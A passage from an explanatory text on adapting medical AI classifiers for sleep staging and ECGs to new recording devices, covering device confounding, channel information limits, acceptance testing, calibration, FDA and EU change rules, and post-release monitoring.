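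The researchers then drew groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score on those two hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

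Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026, *PhysioTRACE*) tested whether an ECG classifier relies on the recording device. They used 8,888 ECGs recorded on two devices at one site, where 82% of the ECGs from one device were normal, compared with 29% from the other. They trained two output layers on top of the same frozen foundation model. One was trained on the original data, and the other, the control, was trained on data weighted so that device and diagnosis were independent.

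They then scored both layers twice on the same held-out ECGs. For each scoring, every ECG got the weight

weight = desired share / actual share

where the shares are those of its combination of device and diagnosis. If normal ECGs from one device make up 40% of the test set and the researcher wants them to count as 10%, each gets a weight of 0.25. One set of weights kept the original link between device and diagnosis, and the other reversed it. A classifier that ignores the device should score about the same both times. The measure of reliance is

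G = (drop for the ordinary layer) − (drop for the control layer)

where each drop is the AUROC with the original link minus the AUROC with the reversed link.

G was 0.023 for ECGFounder and 0.060 for another model, CLEF-Small. For two devices at another site, where device and diagnosis were almost unrelated, G was practically zero. CLEF-Small relied more on the device, even though the device was harder to identify from its output. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could identify the device with an AUROC of 0.90 from CLEF-Small's output and 0.96 from ECGFounder's. Being able to identify the device from a network's output is therefore not enough to show that the network's diagnoses depend on the device.

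Mussabayeva and colleagues also tried to remove the problem by finding the direction in the model's output that best separated the two devices among patients with the same diagnosis, and subtracting it. For ECGFounder, this removed 91% of G and lowered AUROC by only 0.004. For CLEF-Small, it removed 63% of G but lowered AUROC by 0.039, far more than the 0.01 they had decided to tolerate, because the same direction also carried information about the diagnosis.

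The devices were also used in different years and on different patients. A classifier given only age, sex and recording year had a G of 0.061, so the ECG result doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware. An EEG experiment in the same paper does isolate the effect of one part of the recording set-up, the reference electrode. The researchers calculated each recording with three different reference electrodes, then trained an output layer on data where one reference was associated with abnormal EEGs. Reversing this link lowered AUROC by 0.20 to 0.22. Changing only the reference changed the classifier's decision for 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control. The link was artificial, but the experiment shows that a classifier can depend strongly on a choice unrelated to the patient.

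In the CAP database, a public sleep dataset that Ifat and colleagues used, diagnosis is accidentally linked to recording equipment. Recordings from 9 of the 15 healthy people but only 2 of the 79 patients came from recorders other than the main one. Among the healthy people alone, measurements from the signals identified the type of recorder perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Resampling, filtering and rescaling all recordings to a common format lowered this to 0.852, but two stricter versions left it higher, at 0.963 and 0.926. Input matching therefore does not reliably remove confounding. When the researchers scored only the people on the main recorder, balanced accuracy fell from 0.572 to 0.530. Age was an even bigger problem, since age alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.504.

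A researcher can look for confounding by predicting the diagnosis from the device alone, and by scoring the network separately on each device. A pooled score well above the separate scores suggests confounding. Sampling or weighting the training data so that each diagnosis is equally common on every device removes the link between diagnosis and device, as it did for the X-rays, but it requires some patients with each diagnosis on each device. In the CAP database, three of the four patient groups had nobody on the other recorders, so weighting could not help. It is safer to decide before recording starts that patients and healthy people will wear both devices.

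### The new channel lacks the information

When two sleep stages look the same in the new channel, no amount of training can separate them. The best accuracy that any method can reach is

best accuracy = Σ P(x) · max P(y | x), summed over all possible signals x

where the maximum is over the stages y. Suppose that, without a chin channel, 100 epochs look identical and 55 of them are wake and 45 are REM sleep. The best possible network labels all 100 as wake and gets 55 right. Fine-tuning can teach it to choose wake, but it can't pick out the 45.

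The ear strip may be a case where the signal itself limits accuracy. Its EEG signal alone gave 75.3% after fine-tuning, while the eye channel alone gave 82.6% on the same nights with the same labels, so the volunteers and labels were good enough for over 80%. Using both signals gave 82.3%, which was 7.0 points better than the ear signal alone but no better than the eye channel alone. That 7.0-point gain was about twice the gain from pretraining.

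Even so, the results don't prove that the strip lacks the missing information. Nine training nights may be too few to learn an unfamiliar signal, and accuracy on the ear recordings was still improving as Phan and colleagues added people. They also used only one of the strip's possible derivations, although it was the best in earlier work. The eye channel also has an advantage because scorers use eye movements to identify REM sleep.

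A lack of information in the signal is a more convincing explanation when several unrelated methods reach about the same score and adding more labelled people doesn't raise it. Scores on the ear signal were fairly close, at 70.0% for the random forest, 71.9% for SeqSleepNet+ trained from scratch and 75.3% for SeqSleepNet+ after fine-tuning. Training a network on the standard channels from the same nights is another useful check. If that network does no better, the problem is more likely to be the labels or the patients. The F3-F4 recordings showed a milder version of the same limit, which training from scratch did not remove.

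Researchers can also cause this failure when they match inputs. To make recordings comparable, Ifat and colleagues clipped EEG values at ±50 µV, the narrowest range of any recorder in their data. A slow wave of 150 µV from trough to peak then measures 100 µV, the same as a wave that was originally 100 µV. They also removed all frequencies above 25 Hz. Both steps were reasonable for comparing recorders, but a network trained on the result can't use the information those steps removed.

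The most direct remedy is a different electrode. Adding one eye electrode would probably improve an ear device's results more than any change to its network's training. When the hardware is fixed, the researcher can merge the stages that can't be told apart in its signal, for example by reporting N1 and N2 together as light sleep, and leave the distinction between them to a full sleep study.

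## Testing the adapted network and keeping it valid in use

An acceptance test measures how well the fine-tuned network works on people whose data were not used to build it. The researcher should write down the pass criteria before seeing any results. For a sleep device, the network might pass if the confidence interval for its gain in kappa over direct transfer stays above zero, no more than one patient in ten has a kappa below 0.6, and kappa on the old equipment falls by at most 0.02.

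### Designing the acceptance test

The layers to retrain, the learning rate, the stopping point and the filter settings all have to be final before the network receives any test recordings. A cohort of a hundred people can spare a separate test group. With twelve, nested cross-validation makes better use of the labels:

1. Set one patient aside.
2. Compare the candidate strategies by cross-validation among the other eleven, and choose the best.
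3. Fine-tune with that strategy on the eleven, then score the patient who was set aside, once.
4. Repeat until every patient has been set aside.

With four strategies and five divisions of the eleven patients, each round takes 20 training runs to choose a strategy and one to score it, so the twelve rounds take 252 runs. Different rounds may choose different strategies, which is acceptable because the test measures the whole procedure, including the choice. The researcher then repeats the procedure on all twelve patients and puts the resulting network into use. Nobody has tested that exact network, so the first patients recorded after release should provide another check.

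The researcher should also score direct transfer, training from scratch and a simple method such as a random forest on the same test patients. The results should include a score for every patient and every stage, because a mean can hide poor scores. A mean kappa of 0.70 could come from twelve patients who all score about 0.70, or from ten at 0.80 and two at 0.20. If the old recorders stay in service, the test also has to include recordings from them, because fine-tuning can make a network less accurate on the old equipment.

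### How a test can flatter the network

A common error is to cut recordings into overlapping windows and assign the windows to the training and test sets at random. SeqSleepNet takes 20 epochs at a time, and windows that start one epoch apart share 19 of them. If 80% of the windows go into training, the chance that an epoch in the middle of the night appears in no training window is 0.2²⁰, which is practically zero, so the network has trained on the label of nearly every epoch in its test.

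Random division is even worse for a diagnosis, because every window from one patient has the same label. A network that learns to recognise the patient gets the diagnosis right without learning anything about the disease. Chen, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, note that an ECG may still identify a person even without the name, and they treat separation by patient as a minimum requirement.

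Using the test patients to choose the best strategy also inflates its score. Suppose four strategies are equally good and each measured kappa has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the best of the four will on average score about 0.03 above its true value, and the best of twenty about 0.06 above. The real bias is usually smaller, because all the strategies are scored on the same patients and their errors tend to be correlated, but it can still be as large as the gain a researcher hopes to show.

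Some researchers train a network five times from different random seeds and report the spread of the five scores. That spread measures only the variation caused by random differences in training, so it can make a result look more precise than it is. For example, the runs might average 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.01, but if the scores of the twelve test patients have a standard deviation of 0.12, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 0.08 on each side. Averaging the runs for each patient first, then calculating the interval over patients, accounts for the variation between patients.

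Leaving out unusable recordings also raises the score. Chen and colleagues ask researchers to report how many recordings they reject and why, and to count the failures where this matters. If a device gives no usable signal for 20% of patients and the network detects 90% of the cases among the rest, it detects about 72% of all cases.

### Comparing networks patient by patient

Results vary far more between patients than between two reasonable networks, so an ordinary comparison of means can miss a consistent improvement. This invented example has six test patients.

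| Patient | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.55 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.67 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.79 | +0.04 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.85 | +0.01 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.68 | +0.04 |
| Standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

If the researcher treats the two columns as separate groups of people, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.14 to 0.22, which fits a large loss as well as a large gain. A paired comparison uses only the last column:

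margin = 2.57 × 0.019 / √6 ≈ 0.02

The interval now runs from 0.02 to 0.06, so the gain is clear, although the networks and patients have not changed. With cross-validation, the true interval is probably a little wider, because the networks in different rounds share most of their training patients.

The column of differences also shows harm to individuals. Suppose the sixth patient's score had fallen from 0.84 to 0.64. The mean gain would then be 0.005, and the means alone would suggest that fine-tuning did nothing. The individual differences would show that it helped five patients and badly hurt one, and the researcher would want to know why.

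### Thresholds and calibration on the new device

An alarm threshold can stop working on a new device even when the AUROC stays the same. *QTc measurement using Apple Watch electrocardiogram in congenital long QT syndrome* shows how this can happen. The study covered 99 patients with this inherited disorder, in which the heart takes too long to recover after each beat. Their recovery time, corrected for heart rate, averaged 445 ms on lead I of the hospital ECG and 467 ms on the same lead from the watch. An alarm set at 460 ms would therefore classify the average patient as normal on the hospital ECG and abnormal on the watch.

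The watch's intervals were 22 ms longer on average, but for most patients the difference ranged from 53 ms longer to 10 ms shorter. Raising the threshold by 22 ms would therefore correct the average but still leave errors for individual patients. The investigators measured the intervals themselves, but the same offset would affect a network that depends on that interval. RELAY's hospital threshold failed in a similar way on the handheld ECG device.

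Calibration is the agreement between a network's probabilities and what actually happens. If a network gives 100 patients a 20% probability of disease, about 20 of them should have it. Researchers check this by grouping patients with similar probabilities and counting the cases in each group. Fine-tuning on a small cohort can make a network overconfident even while its accuracy holds up. A standard correction, known as Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, on labelled patients from the new device:

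log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b · log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the network's probability and p′ the corrected one. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81. If b is positive, the correction keeps the patients in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. The patients used to fit a and b can't also be test patients.

The rarity of a disease matters as much as the threshold. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* describes sharp falls in positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, when ECG programs move from specialist centres to groups where the disease is less common. In a 2022 study that El-Medany and colleagues cite, a program to detect a weak heart from smartwatch ECGs had an AUROC of 0.934, yet only about 22 to 23% of its alarms were correct.

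The recorder can change this share too. Anumana sells a program that detects cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart, from 12-lead ECGs. Its validation summary, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces, gives a sensitivity of 78.1% and a specificity of 80.3% on GE recorders, and 80.6% and 92.9% on Philips recorders. If 100 of 10,000 tested patients had the disease, there would be 78 correct alarms and about 1,950 false ones at the GE rates, and 81 correct and about 700 false at the Philips rates. The hospitals' patients also differed, so the recorders may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a hospital that switches from one make to the other should check its false alarm rate again.

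### New hospitals, new patients and new devices

Medical papers use "validation" for several kinds of test. Chen and colleagues distinguish external validation, which tests a fixed network on data from somewhere else, from prospective validation, which tests it on patients recorded after the researchers have set the protocol. An external test can use old recordings, and a prospective test can take place in the hospital that built the network. El-Medany and colleagues add that neither has to involve a new device. The table gives examples from the two reviews.

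| Test | What is new | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective external validation | The hospital and its patients | A detector of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (thickened heart muscle) on ECGs from Switzerland, the UK and South Korea | AUROC of 0.922 |
| Prospective validation | The patients, recorded under a protocol set beforehand | Alerts for the same disease on about 146,000 ECGs in five health systems | 4,348 alerts, and 17 new diagnoses among 217 enrolled patients |
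| Cross-device validation | The recorder | A detector of weak hearts, moved from hospital lead I to an Apple Watch | AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.82 |
| Randomised trial | The care that doctors give | Alerts about weak hearts on hospital wards | 34.2% of heart scans confirmed the problem with alerts, 20.2% without |

The Apple Watch example comes from a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues, which El-Medany and colleagues describe. AUROC fell by less than 0.03 when the researchers moved their lead I networks to another hospital, so an ordinary external test would have missed the larger drops between devices. AUROC for detecting weak hearts fell by 0.06 on the watch and by 0.13, to 0.75, on another single-lead recorder. Fine-tuning on recordings from each device raised these values to 0.85 and 0.86. A network for new equipment therefore needs testing on that equipment even if it has already passed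 tests at several hospitals.

In a cross-device test, the same people should wear both devices, at the same time if possible. *Paired clinical 12 lead and apple watch electrocardiogram data repository* describes a collection in which survivors of childhood cancer had a hospital ECG and then recorded one on a watch while sitting upright. The two recordings were 42 minutes apart on average. Posture and heart rate affect an ECG, so some of the difference between the recordings comes from changes in the person rather than the device.

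### Changing a cleared network in the United States

In the United States, many of these programs reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the FDA's letter to Anumana, a later change needs a new notification if it is a major change in intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a network for another recorder can easily meet the second condition.

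A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission. The manufacturer still has labelling and quality control duties, as Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The guidance also allows local adaptation, in which the manufacturer retrains the network for individual hospitals, so different hospitals end up with different versions.

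Two of Anumana's products show the difference a plan can make. Its program for detecting a weak heart already had clearance when the company filed a new 510(k) to add two Philips recorders, the PageWriter TC50 and TC30 (Innolitics, *ECG-AI Low Ejection Fraction (LEF) 12-Lead algorithm (1010)*, 2025). The FDA (2025) received the application on 4 March and cleared it almost five months later, on 28 July. The summary lists only checks of the software and its labelling as performance evidence, with no new accuracy figures for the two recorders. The plan that came with this clearance covers performance improvements but not further recorders.

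In April 2026, the FDA cleared the amyloidosis program with a broader plan, which includes adding new ECG recorders. Before Anumana can add one, it has to run a retrospective study with newly acquired recordings from that device. The lower end of the 95% interval has to exceed the worst performance seen on the recorders already accepted, for both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the minimum for sensitivity were GE's 78.1%, and the new recorder did as well as Philips did, at 80.6%. The interval could then extend at most 0.025 below the estimate:

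1.96 × √(0.806 × 0.194 / n) < 0.025, so n > 960

Anumana would need about 960 people with a rare disease, all recorded on the new device. If the new device reached 85%, about 100 would be enough. A dozen patients can be enough to fine-tune a sleep network, but they are far too few for this kind of proof.

The amyloidosis plan also lets Anumana improve the program's accuracy, provided that it adds at least 20% new data to the validation set each time. Much of the old set can be reused in every round, so a version that beats its predecessor partly by luck on those recordings may pass. This is a mild form of using the test patients to choose the best strategy, and the new data reduce the problem but don't remove it.

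Not every manufacturer has a plan for new recorders, and some have no plan at all. The FDA (2025) cleared Tempus ECG-Low EF, another program for weak hearts, without one. Medicalgorithmics filed a new 510(k) to extend its heart-rhythm program from two-lead recorders to single-lead chest patches, according to Innolitics' *DeepRhythmAI* (2025).

Cleared sleep programs can be just as closely tied to their equipment. The FDA (2024) cleared SleepStageML, from Beacon Biosignals, with a change plan. According to the summary published by Innolitics, the program's input must come from attended sleep studies that follow the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's (AASM) recommendations on sampling rate, EEG channels and electrode positions, so a home recording from an ear strip doesn't qualify. AASM's *FDA authorizes Dreem 3S algorithm updates* describes a separate plan for updating the staging program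 of Beacon's dry-electrode headband. A hospital that retrains a cleared network itself can't rely on the manufacturer's plan, which covers only the changes and methods that the FDA reviewed.

### The rules in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an independent organisation called a notified body certifies most diagnostic software, and the manufacturer has to tell it about substantial changes. El-Medany and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act may also class such software as high-risk, depending on its device class and the assessment it needs. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices were not due to apply before August 2027.

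The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act or alters the intended purpose. A manufacturer who expects to fine-tune a network for new recorders therefore has good reason to describe the fine-tuning in the first application, much as in an American plan. Under either law, a hospital that modifies a certified network can take on the legal duties of its manufacturer.

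El-Medany and colleagues write that approval may apply to a particular combination of program and recorder. If the manufacturer stops selling the recorder or changes it substantially, the hospital may have to validate the network again even though its weights have not changed.

### Monitoring after release

A firmware update can change the default filter without anyone in the sleep laboratory noticing. Every stored recording should therefore include the recorder model, firmware version, electrode type, derivation, sampling rate and filter settings. A program can compare these with the acceptance test values and raise an alert if any differ.

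The network's output can also reveal a change without any new labels. Suppose the network assigns 18% of the night to N3 on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points between patients, and the laboratory records 25 people a week. The weekly average then has a standard error of

7 / √25 = 1.4 points

An alert at three standard errors goes off when the average falls below 13.8% or rises above 22.2%. If nothing has changed, this should happen by chance about once in 370 weeks. The same method works for the share of rejected recordings, the amplitude of each channel, the power in each frequency band and the share of ECGs that trigger an alarm.

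An alert is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the network has failed, since a new clinic for older patients would also lower the share of N3. The network can fail without triggering an alert if it confuses two stages equally often in both directions, because its averages stay the same. Human scorers should therefore still label a few randomly chosen nights each month, without seeing the network's output.

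| Change | First check | When to repeat the labelled audit |
|---|---|---|
| New electrodes, positions or reference | Record several people with the old and new versions at once | Always |
| Firmware update or new amplifier | Play the same stored signals into both versions and compare the files | If the files still differ after input matching |
| New filter default or sampling rate | Restore the old setting, or match the new recordings to it | If the recorder has removed activity that the network needs |
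| New patient group | Compare ages, diagnoses and the shares of each stage | If the group was missing from the acceptance test |
| New scorers or scoring rules | Have old and new scorers label the same nights | If they disagree more than the old scorers did with each other |
| Retrained network | Run the old and new networks on the same stored nights | Always, including recordings from the old equipment |

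Stored signals can't test an electrode's contact with the skin, so a new electrode always needs recordings from people. Each repeated audit should also check the alarm threshold and calibration, because a small change in the signal can make them wrong before it affects the AUROC.
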